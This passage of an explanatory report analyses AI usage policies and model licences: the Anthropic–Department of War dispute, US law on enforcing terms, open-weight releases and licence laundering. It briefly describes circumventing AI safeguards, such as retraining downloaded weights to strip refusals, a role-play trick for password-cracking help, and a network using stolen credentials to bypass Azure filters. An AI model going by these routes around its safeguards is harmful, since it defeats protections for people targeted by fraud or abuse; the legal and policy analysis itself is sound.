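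For now, Lin's injunction blocks the designation under Section 3252, but the department can keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 Act. Mondaq advises that contractors don't have to remove Claude from their work for the department until a contracting officer instructs them in writing to do so.

### What each side can reasonably ask for

A military buyer needs to know that a tool will work when lives depend on it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) criticised Lin for giving this need too little weight. He argued that an essential supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

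Even a restriction that exists only on paper can create this uncertainty. An officer planning an operation might have to decide whether a partly automated air defence system counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". If she guesses wrong, the supplier may object afterwards or refuse to provide the next model. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

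A supplier often knows more than its customer about how its product fails. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was based on its view of what Claude could do reliably, and a buyer that wants dependable tools should want to hear such warnings. A company also has reason to refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even when the law permits it. Amodei offered to help the department leave rather than insisting that it remain a customer on Anthropic's terms.

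The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest. Thayer agrees that a company may decline the government's business, and Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and that he had many other suppliers. They disagree about how much a company should lose for refusing. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The prospect of losing that much may lead other developers to accept contract terms they consider unsafe.

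The need for reliable tools justifies some of the government's measures better than others. It's a good reason not to put Claude in a weapons system if the department expects refusals. It's a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude to write accounting software for the department, because the finished software won't refuse commands during a battle. It's no reason to ban a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic.

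The department could also reduce the risk by testing. It already tries each new Claude model on tasks similar to its planned uses, and the model doesn't change after deployment. The model could still refuse a request that nobody thought to test, so the department would need a second model in reserve for the most urgent work. It could also ask the developer for a written list of the tasks the model is trained to decline.

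OpenAI's arrangement is less predictable because OpenAI can update its classifiers at any time, so a request that worked on Monday could fail on Tuesday. By the majority's definition, OpenAI also "arranges, operates, or controls" how its product works, and it can do so in the middle of an operation. The two companies differ mainly in that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and the department trusts it to keep to that. OpenAI told the government that it shouldn't label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

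The government's need for good models may protect a developer that refuses a contract term. In April, about a month after the department excluded Anthropic, the NSA, one of the department's intelligence agencies, was starting to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

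## Will courts enforce usage terms and model licences?

Neither court in the Anthropic dispute had to decide whether the company could enforce its usage policy, because Anthropic was challenging its own exclusion rather than suing someone for misusing Claude. American law offers a developer four main legal claims against someone who breaks its rules.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Whom it can sue | What it can win |
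|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The user agreed to the terms and broke them | Usually only people who agreed | Money for the developer's own losses, and sometimes an injunction (a court order to stop) |
| Copyright infringement | The developer owns a copyright, and someone copied the work without permission | Anyone who copied it, even without seeing the terms | An injunction, and money for losses or a sum within limits set by statute |
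| Trade secret theft | The information was valuable because it was secret, the developer took reasonable care of it, and someone obtained or used it improperly | The thief, and people who knowingly use what the thief took | An injunction and money |
| Computer misuse | Someone entered a computer, or part of one, without permission | The intruder | An injunction and money; the state can also prosecute |

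In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that all four are weak against people who merely break an AI developer's terms. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, would welcome this result for some terms, especially bans on building a competing model, but they see a downside to losing others.

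### Who owns the answers and the weights?

Copyright would be a developer's most useful claim, because it works against people who never accepted the terms. But the developer has to own a copyright in whatever those people copied.

A developer probably owns no copyright in its model's answers. The US Copyright Office announced in 2023 that it would not register material that a machine produces without a human's creative control. It compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives an artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare leaves the rhymes and the wording to the model. If anyone did enough to own the poem, it would be the user. Most developers don't claim to own the answers. OpenAI's terms, for example, transfer to the user whatever rights the company has in them.

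Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the training data and method, but nobody chooses the billions of individual numbers that training produces. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning a prompt into an answer.

One objection is that copyright protects ordinary software even as binary that no human can read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer wrote the code that was compiled into that binary, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The distinction is reasonable, but a court could disagree, because they base it on analogy with other kinds of work and not on a court ruling about weights.

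A developer might also claim copyright in its selection of training data and argue that the weights contain that selection. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work, because developers collect and filter most of the data automatically. The argument would also be dangerous for the developer, because it would support the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work.

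Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but that software is fairly simple, and a user can load the same weights with a different program.

In March 2023, without going to court, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to have unofficial copies of Llama removed from the internet. It gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

### Conditions and promises

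Even if copyright protects model weights, a user who breaks a rule in the licence doesn't necessarily infringe that copyright. American courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and covenants, which are promises the user makes in return for that permission.

Suppose a licence lets people copy a program only if they keep the author's name on every copy. Someone who removes the name has no permission to copy the program, so the author can sue for infringement. Now suppose the licence instead lets people copy the program and makes them promise not to send spam with it. A spammer has broken the promise but still had permission to copy, so the author can sue only for breach of contract.

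In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source software licence could be enforceable copyright conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court considered Blizzard's ban on programs that play its online game World of Warcraft automatically. The court treated the ban as a promise rather than a copyright condition. It held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's rights under copyright law, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

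A rule that users must attach the licence to every copy of a model could be a condition, because it concerns distribution. But most rules in a usage policy look more like Blizzard's ban, because they concern what people do with the model's answers, such as giving unsupervised medical advice. So even if a developer persuaded a court that copyright protects its weights, it might have only a contract claim against most people who broke its usage policy. The developer could improve its position by writing that the licence ends when a user breaks any rule, because that user would then have no permission to make further copies.

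### When copyright law overrides a contract

A developer can sue for breach of contract without owning anything, but it has to show that the user agreed to the terms, which is usually easy. American courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a box. They are less consistent about terms that merely appear next to a sign-in button, and tend not to enforce terms that a user would have to search the site to find. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms when they open an account, and Meta requires the same before they download Llama from its official source. But Henderson and Lemley found a web page that let people use Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, without showing them any terms.

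A harder problem for developers is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. Most courts apply this bar even to material that copyright leaves unprotected, such as facts. Otherwise a company could use its terms of service to give itself a right that Congress chose not to grant.

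Courts disagree about how many contracts this affects. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed the decision.

The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms, but it didn't own the lyrics. The court rejected the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost the same as a company training its model on answers from a rival's model. The rival doesn't own the answers either, and it uses its terms to try to control what others do with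 copies of them.

In 2024, Judge William Alsup went further in a federal trial court in California. X Corp. had sued Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts from X. X's users own their posts, and X has only a licence to display them. Alsup ruled that X was using its terms to create "its own private copyright system", which conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. He said he was concerned with terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies.

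Other judges don't have to follow Alsup, but if they do, OpenAI's custom contracts with large partners will be much easier to enforce than the standard terms on its website.

Bans on using a model to build a competitor are the rules most vulnerable to preemption. Judges may also dislike these bans because they restrict competition, or because the developers who impose them claim a right to train on other people's work without permission.

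Rules against harmful uses have a better chance of surviving copyright preemption. A ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy, and a ban on writing malware protects the public, so neither is just a substitute for copyright. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that uses ChatGPT to write replies for a disinformation campaign on social media. The group copies text in and out of ChatGPT, which favours preemption, but OpenAI could answer that it objects to the deception and the damage to its reputation, not the copying. Henderson and Lemley think some courts would accept this argument, though under Alsup's approach even these terms could fail.

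Developers have more reason to sue over the weaker terms, which restrict competitors, because a competitor takes their customers. Contract damages normally cover only the developer's own loss. But if a user makes fake nude pictures of an actress, she suffers most of the harm, and she has no contract with the user.

### Secrets and break-ins

Trade secret law would help a developer against someone who stole the weights of a closed model, but not once the developer has published the weights. The law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works. A rival that trains on a model's answers could argue that it has only reverse engineered the model, although it is unclear whether courts would agree.

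For years, many courts let websites use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-misuse law, against visitors who had broken their terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using a computer for a forbidden purpose. Hacking past a password to reach blocked content can still violate the law.

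Some scholars argue that getting past a model's trained refusals could also be unauthorised access. Henderson and Lemley disagree, because a user who gets an answer about password cracking by pretending to teach a cybersecurity class has asked a question in a form that the model answers. The case for unauthorised access is even weaker for a downloaded model, because the developer has given the user access to all of it.

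The Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2024, the Copyright Office concluded that getting around a model's safeguards doesn't violate this ban.

### When A passes a model to B

Suppose A downloads an image model from its developer and clicks to accept the licence. The licence bans sexual images of real people without their consent, bans removing the model's safeguards, and requires anyone who shares the model to attach the same terms. A trains the model further so that it stops refusing requests for such images, then gives B a copy without the licence. B uses it to make fake nude pictures of a colleague.

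The developer has a contract claim against A, who agreed to the terms and broke two of them. A made no pictures, so the developer can't rely on the ban on sexual images. It also has to show what it lost, which is difficult if it gives the model away.

A could reply that copyright law preempts the sharing rule because the rule controls the distribution of copies. If copyright protects the weights, the rule's connection to distribution helps make it a condition of the licence, and A has infringed by breaking it. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the same connection may make the rule unenforceable as a contract.

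B never agreed to anything, so the developer can't sue B for breach of contract. If copyright protects the weights, B had no permission to copy them, and the developer could get an injunction even if B had never heard of the licence. Even if A had put a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 on the copy, that wouldn't help B, since A can't give away rights that belong to the developer.

If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the developer has few legal claims against B. It published the model, so there is no trade secret, and B didn't break into a computer. If B had persuaded A to break the licence, the developer could claim that B interfered with its contract, but American courts have rejected similar claims in cases about copying data from websites. The colleague may be able to sue B, and B may have committed a crime, but neither depends on the developer's licence.

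The same gap affects California's AI Transparency Act, which makes developers require by contract that licensees keep a system's ability to label its output.

### Other countries

Courts outside the United States could decide much of this differently. Preemption in this form comes from the relationship between American federal and state law, so a foreign court might treat a ban on training competing models as an ordinary contract term. The European Union also gives companies a separate right, which American law lacks, in databases they have invested heavily in.

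These differences would help more against A than against B. A foreign contract also normally binds only the people who agreed to it. A set of weights may not count as a database, and scholars cited by Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright in Canada or the EU protects weights. European consumer law also lets courts refuse to enforce unfair terms against individuals, so A might have a defence there too.

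### Have developers gone to court?

Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms. They thought developers held back because the claims were weak and risked setting a bad precedent. They doubted that cost was the reason, because the largest developers can easily afford lawyers.

Winning could also hurt a developer, because many websites' terms now forbid AI companies to train on their content. If a court enforced the developer's own ban on training, those websites could cite the judgment against it.

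A case Microsoft began in 2024 comes close to an exception. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four people, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers of tools for bypassing AI services' safeguards. They belonged to a network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, whose members got into customers' accounts using login credentials they found exposed in public sources. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, filed in a federal court in Virginia, accuses the defendants of misusing the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, to make images, including intimate pictures of celebrities without their consent.

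Microsoft's suit fits Henderson and Lemley's argument, because they expected claims against people who get around a login to do better than claims based on terms alone. Someone who made the same pictures through their own account would have broken the same kind of usage rule without getting around a login. Even a complete victory for Microsoft would therefore be little evidence that a developer can enforce its terms against its own customers.

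Public authorities have also acted where developers haven't. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make nonconsensual intimate images. The city relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it didn't need to show that the operators had accepted a licence.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of violating its terms of service. This dispute would be a more direct test if it reached a court. A contract claim would be difficult even if Anthropic could prove who was responsible. The resellers who opened the accounts may have accepted its terms, but a company that bought access from a reseller could argue, like B, that it never agreed. The rule against training a competing model is also the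 kind most vulnerable to preemption. The fake accounts strengthen Anthropic's position because it could accuse the companies of deception as well as copying. If it won, it would still have to collect any money from companies in China.

AI companies can also face such claims. On November 26, 2025, the legal publisher Fastcase sued Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers, for breach of contract and trademark infringement. According to Law360's *Legal Publisher Says AI Firm Made Improper Use Of Database* (2025), a licence let Alexi use Fastcase's collection of court decisions only for internal research. Fastcase alleges that Alexi used the collection to train and run a competing product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports that, before the suit, Alexi denied any breach.

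The case raises an issue similar to that of enforcing a model's terms. Court decisions themselves have no copyright in the United States, so Fastcase is partly using a contract to control material that anyone may copy. Fastcase has a stronger claim than most AI developers would have against an ordinary user, because it made an agreement with another company about a specific use.

### What terms do without a judgment

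A developer that serves its own model can enforce its terms without a court by closing a customer's account. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group that supported him. OpenAI didn't have to prove a loss or identify everyone who had used the chatbot. The written policy still matters, because a paying customer might otherwise sue the developer for withdrawing the service without a valid reason.

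Terms also influence companies that could afford to pay damages. A bank's lawyers won't want to spend two years proving that a licence is unenforceable, even if they expect to win, so they may tell the bank to follow the licence or choose another model. Henderson and Lemley add that many people feel bound by a contract whether or not a court would enforce it.

This pressure often works best on people who pose little danger. Llama 3.2's terms forbid users from bypassing its safety measures, with no exception for researchers testing them. A university might stop a useful experiment because of this rule, while an anonymous user making fake nude pictures would probably ignore it.

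*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) shows how other clauses can make doubtful terms harder to challenge. The paper examines the terms of 86 generative AI tools, focusing on copyright and legal disputes rather than forbidden uses. About 51% required arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, compared with the 66% that an earlier study found across other online businesses. But most of the AI terms also required disputes to be heard where the provider is based, and most limited the damages a user could win.

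These clauses have more effect together than separately. Newman and Sawicki describe a user bound by every type of clause that appears in more than half of the terms. That user couldn't go to court or sue for negligence, and would probably receive no more than $100 even if they won a claim.

The same clauses could keep a usage rule from being tested. Suppose a developer closes a small company's account under a rule that a court would refuse to enforce. To challenge the decision, the company might have to pay for arbitration in another state in the hope of winning $100. It would probably give up. If it won, the decision might remain confidential, so the next customer couldn't use it.

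Developers can also threaten users with large claims. Most of the terms require users to cover the provider's losses if their use of the tool leads to a claim against the provider. In Newman and Sawicki's example, a jury orders a provider to pay $300,000 for ten images that infringe copyright, and the provider then demands the money from the user who requested them. They concede that providers have commercial reasons not to bankrupt their customers, but a bankrupt provider's trustee might have to pursue every possible claim.

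Henderson and Lemley are more sceptical that such a claim would succeed. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned users that it would collect money from them if their infringement cost it anything. Henderson and Lemley thought preemption might defeat a claim under that term. But most users don't know about this defence, and few could afford to rely on it when facing a demand for $300,000.

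Declaring a term void may not stop companies from using it. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, yet employers kept putting them in contracts. Newman and Sawicki cite research which found that such agreements discourage workers from leaving even where the law makes them unenforceable. They therefore recommend that lawmakers void the most one-sided AI terms and penalise companies that keep using them, especially when they use several together.

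Penalties for including unenforceable terms make sense when a term's status is clear, such as a limit on damages that a statute has banned. They would be risky for usage rules while courts still disagree about preemption, because a developer that could be fined might delete its ban on impersonation along with its ban on competitors.

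## What happens to the rules once weights can be downloaded?

A developer that hosts its own model can enforce even a legally doubtful rule by closing a user's account, but it can't do this to someone running a downloaded copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer can't recall weights after publishing them, because people can keep copying and sharing them indefinitely.

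### What someone with the weights can do

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a fairly small model for coding and office work, on August 10, 2026. Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models, explains how to run it in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model has 30 billion weights and fits on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A compressed version runs on weaker machines.

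A person who runs the model this way sends nothing to Meta. If they ask for help with a fraud, Meta doesn't receive the prompt, can't connect it with their earlier prompts and doesn't know who they are.

The developer may publish a classifier for people to run alongside the model. But the model works just as well without it, and anyone who installs the classifier can change the score at which it triggers or ignore its output.

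The person can also train the model further. Hugging Face estimates that one of these processors is enough for light retraining and eight are enough to retrain the whole model. A shop might do this to teach the model about its products. The same process can weaken trained refusals. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that even well-meaning users can accidentally damage a model's safety training while adapting it for something else, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

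Someone who alters a downloaded model can publish it under a new name. People who download that version may never see the original licence or learn that the model once refused certain requests.

The largest models are harder to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Running it takes a server with many processors, so most people will use K3 through a company that hosts it. That company can see the traffic and can choose to run a classifier and ban users.

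A model's size may soon stop limiting who can run it. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that two Mac Studio desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory, can run it together. A small company could own both machines, and nobody outside the company would see what the model was doing.

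Open weights can also weaken the rules on closed models. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5, and Digital Trends reported in July that the company had not publicly responded. Any such answers would have passed Anthropic's classifiers, so they probably would have taught K3 little of what the classifiers block. But if copying Fable 5 made K3 more capable in general, people can now use some of that ability without Anthropic's classifiers or its 30-day rule.

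### What the licences restrict

Meta made its usage policy part of the licence for its older Llama models. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow the policy, and anyone who distributes copies must include a notice naming the licence. The Llama 4 policy, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed to it. Meta is trying to bind people who got the model from someone else, but a court may not accept that a person agreed to terms they never saw.

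Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, also list forbidden uses. The research project BigScience wrote one for its language model BLOOM. But the standard open-source licences Apache 2.0 and MIT let people use a model for any purpose. In August 2026, Meta gave up the kind of usage rules it had attached to Llama by choosing Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer.

Moonshot AI's licences are mostly permissive, with special terms for large businesses. Any product that used Kimi K2 and had more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence has the same rule with the new name, and adds one for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, it needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Both rules also cover models that other people derive from K3.

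The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* quotes the definition of a company that sells access as one whose customers have meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. A company doesn't count if it only builds K3 into one feature of its own product or only passes requests to another host.

Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open use the same threshold. According to the Financial Express article *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a commercial licence before they sell access to the model.

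| Model | Licence | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Meta's own | A usage policy |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None on how people use the model |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Larger companies need an agreement to sell access |
| Gemma (Google), January 2026 | Google's own | A separate usage policy |
| Qwen (Alibaba), January 2026 | Mostly Apache 2.0 | A usage policy that the licence and model cards don't mention |
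| DeepSeek | MIT for some models, its own for others | A list of forbidden uses in DeepSeek's own licence |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own, based on MIT | Larger companies need an agreement to sell access, and the biggest products must display the name |
| BLOOM | RAIL | A list of forbidden uses |

Rules about selling access are much easier to enforce than rules about harmful use. If a cloud company sells K3 without an agreement, Moonshot can find out by reading the company's price list, and it knows whom to sue. If someone uses Llama at home to write threatening messages, Meta will probably never find out.

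*Kimi's Tightrope* (Graham and Xu) calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Graham and Xu expect Moonshot to get a share of the revenue. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at about Moonshot's price. The prices don't show whether those providers had signed agreements.

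Moonshot could use such agreements to make hosts run a classifier or ban people who misuse K3. That would give it some of the influence Anthropic has over Amazon's cloud. But a company that runs K3 only for its own staff doesn't need an agreement, so Moonshot would have no similar influence over it.

The agreements may also make K3 easier for governments to control, because an American cloud company that has to sign a contract with Moonshot is easier to regulate than one that only has to download a file. When Moonshot released the weights, the US government was considering ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open models. Graham and Xu see the new licence as a source of risk for this reason.

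### When a user ignores the licence

Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that the Chinese military used Llama models, although Meta's terms explicitly banned this, and treat it as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. If the allegation is true, Meta could do very little about it. It couldn't switch off the copies, and suing a foreign military would have had almost no chance of changing how that military used them. The allegation doesn't show how useful Llama was or whether the military could have got the same help from another model.

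The US Department of War spent months arguing with Anthropic over two contractual bans. A military that downloads a model can avoid such a dispute. It doesn't have to tell the developer that it has the model, and it can keep using its copy even if the licence ends permission when a user breaks a rule.

Meta depends on other people to report violations, and it provides an email address for reporting forbidden or unlicensed uses of Llama. This could work when a company advertises a product that openly breaks the rules, or when an employee reports her employer, but it won't uncover a person working alone.

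Organisations that want to obey the rules can also ask for an exception. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, government agencies and others to contact the company about uses its terms don't allow. A university that wants to test Llama's safeguards could ask permission to bypass them, but someone planning a fraud has no reason to ask.

### Can a usage policy accompany an Apache licence?

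Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that combining a standard licence with a separate usage policy doesn't work, because Apache 2.0 leaves no room for rules about use.

The researchers examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They searched each model card for terms related to safety, and checked the model's licence and whether it had a usage policy. Nearly all the models had a card, and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 106 models, or 21.2%, had what the researchers counted as a usage policy. Of the 500 models, 17.8% had a custom licence containing rules about use, such as Llama's, and another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which had a separate policy.

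The count depends heavily on how the researchers treated Qwen, Alibaba's model family, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would have raised the share of models with a policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. The researchers were probably right to leave it out, since someone who downloads Qwen has little reason to know the policy exists.

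The legal argument starts with the broad permission Apache 2.0 gives users to use, change and share the work. The licence sets conditions for sharing it, but obeying a usage policy isn't one of them. Standard open-source licences also take effect without the user agreeing to anything. If Alibaba accused a Qwen user of breaking its policy, the user could therefore answer that Apache 2.0 had already permitted what they did.

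This argument is strong when the policy is only on the developer's website. It is weaker when people must accept the policy before downloading the model, because they have then made a separate promise to the developer. But that promise wouldn't bind a friend who got a copy from them under Apache 2.0.

A company that hosts an Apache-licensed model can also set rules for its own service. NVIDIA (2026) offers a trial of Muse Glimmer under its own terms of service and model agreement, and notes that Apache 2.0 covers the base model. A user who dislikes NVIDIA's terms can download the weights from Hugging Face instead.

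Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching a usage policy to it. This would remove the contradiction between the licence and the policy. It wouldn't help a developer find out who was breaking the policy, and it would still be unclear whether copyright protects weights at all. The researchers accept that lawsuits won't be enough and suggest that hosting sites also act against models that people repeatedly misuse.

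The new licence would also no longer be open source in the usual sense. *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* (Jasser, 2026) explains that "open source" has long meant freedom for anyone to use the software for any purpose. A ban on surveillance, however sensible, is incompatible with that freedom. Developers who want the reputation and wide adoption that come with an open-source licence therefore have a reason to leave such bans out.

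### What happens to licences along the supply chain

Even when a developer writes rules into its licence, downstream users may not see them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often licences change as people build on one another's work in *Don't Trust the Label*. They call the loss or replacement of the original terms "license laundering".

They studied chains with three links: a dataset, a model trained on it, and an application that uses the model. They found the datasets and models on Hugging Face, where some developers list their training data. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications that called those models. They found 232,270 chains, made up of 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. They sorted the licence labels into seven categories, including "unknown".

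In 91,067 chains, or about 39%, something with an unknown licence led to something with a definite one. For example, Meta trained its image model ConvNeXt on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of images with no declared licence, yet the model is labelled Apache 2.0. A programmer who sees that label may assume that all the rights are settled, even though nobody has established what the owners of the images allow.

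That figure concerns missing licences, so it doesn't show how often people drop a ban on harmful use. A more relevant result covers licences written for AI models, including Llama's and the RAILs, which Jewitt and colleagues put in their own category. When an application used a model from this category, the application's own licence stayed in the category only 4.2% of the time and was a permissive one, such as MIT, 77.9% of the time. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, 314 had dropped its type of licence.

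The researchers compared licence labels, not the full text of licences, so their numbers don't prove that 96% of applications broke the rules. An application's label usually describes the code its programmer wrote, and that code may fetch the model from Hugging Face, where it still has its original licence. A programmer can put an MIT licence on a recipe app that uses Llama without claiming that Llama itself is under MIT. The comparison also doesn't show whether anyone used these applications for a forbidden purpose.

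The study shows that an application's licence label is a poor guide to the rules on the model inside it. A business could install an application labelled with the MIT licence, use it to monitor employees, and never learn that the model's licence bans surveillance. Such mismatches may be more or less common among models outside the study, because the researchers could trace only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data.

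Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of the datasets and models behind each project and warn people when the terms conflict. This would help the business in the example. To deal with people who would ignore a warning, the researchers suggest that owners rely on contracts or control who can download the work.

### What a developer can still do

A developer can make people identify themselves and accept its terms before they download a model. The developer then has a record of who took a copy and a better contract claim against them. This requirement also discourages some people who only wanted to experiment with something harmful. But it controls only the first download. One person who shares the files, whether they gave a real name or a false one, can make the model available to everyone else.

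Hosting sites can remove a model that breaks their rules, such as one trained to make sexual images of real people. Removal makes the model harder to find, which may deter beginners, but it doesn't affect copies people already have, as Meta found with Llama in 2023. Very large models may be easier to contain because few people can afford to store and distribute 1.4 terabytes, though large companies can do so easily.

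A developer can also try to recognise its model inside someone else's product. Before release, it can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If another company's chatbot gives the same answer, it probably contains that model. This kind of fingerprint would be useful to Moonshot, which can question any product that has to display the name "Kimi K3" because those products are open to the public. But the other company could retrain the model until the answer disappears. The developer also can't use a fingerprint to find a model that someone runs in private, or to learn what the customers of a public product do with it.

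Other measures are built into the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open models, and Mint reports that the model met the company's criteria for release. The training may prevent misuse of the model as Meta published it, but it has less effect on anyone willing to retrain the model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may give longer-lasting protection. If a model wasn't trained on detailed papers about making a virus more infectious, removing its refusals won't expose what those papers contain. Someone would have to find the papers, work out which ones matter, and either train the model on them or put the text in a prompt. That might stop a beginner, but not a virologist, who could do much of it without the model.

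Leaving papers out of the training data to prevent misuse makes a model less useful, because the same papers help people develop vaccines. A developer that left out too much would have to train the model again. The method also does little against fraud or harassment, because a model that can write a convincing letter from a bank can also write a fake one, and no developer could remove the ability to write letters.

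### The case for releasing weights

Some people who avoid a developer's rules have good reasons. A hospital that can't let Anthropic store patients' conversations for 30 days could run an open model on its own computers. A researcher can retrain an open model to study how refusals work, which she can't do through most APIs. Users also keep an open model when its developer changes its terms, is bought by a competitor or receives an order from its government.

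Developers' rules can also be bad, and the freedom that lets people remove a ban on malware from a downloaded model also lets them remove political censorship. When Jasser asked the Kimi app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, it refused to answer. He didn't test the weights, so the refusal may have come from a filter on Moonshot's servers, which a person who downloads K3 can avoid. If the refusal came from training, they may be able to remove it.

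On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published a letter urging the US government not to place sweeping restrictions on open models. They argued that these models support innovation and cybersecurity research and let people use AI on private infrastructure. Digital Trends reports that the number of supporters grew from 25 to 50 within a day. It lists OpenAI and Google among the supporters and says Amazon and Anthropic did not sign. Many supporters have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, whose chief executive backed the campaign, sells the processors people need to run the models.

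The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open models specifically, so they relied partly on research about open-source software, which is projected in one study to contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run. They wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. Smaller harms had already occurred, including the fake nude images that led San Francisco to sue several websites in 2024. K3 is far more capable than the models available in 2025, so their safety record is weaker evidence of what people might do with it.

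A developer's decision whether to release a model also matters less if a similar one is already available. Suppose a company withholds a model because it could help people write malware, but anyone can download K3, which is just as capable of helping them. Withholding the model then protects the company's reputation more than the public. This argument doesn't apply to the first company to release a model with a dangerous ability, and any company can persuade itself that a competitor will soon release one anyway.

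Meta now releases the weights of Muse Spark Open but keeps its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Performance is a commercial reason as well as a technical one, so it is hard to know how much safety influenced the decision.

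Özcan and colleagues would base the decision about how widely to release a model on evidence that its developer can manage the risks, with wider release for safer models and restricted access for more dangerous ones. They found no standard that developers generally follow, so one company can publish a model with abilities that another considers too dangerous to release.

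## Why would outsiders follow a developer's published verdicts?

A person who downloads a model gets no classifier unless they install one. Many websites that host AI-generated text and pictures have no dealings with any model's developer. A developer can't make the operators of these systems check anything, but it can publish classifiers or their verdicts for operators who want them.

### What a developer can publish

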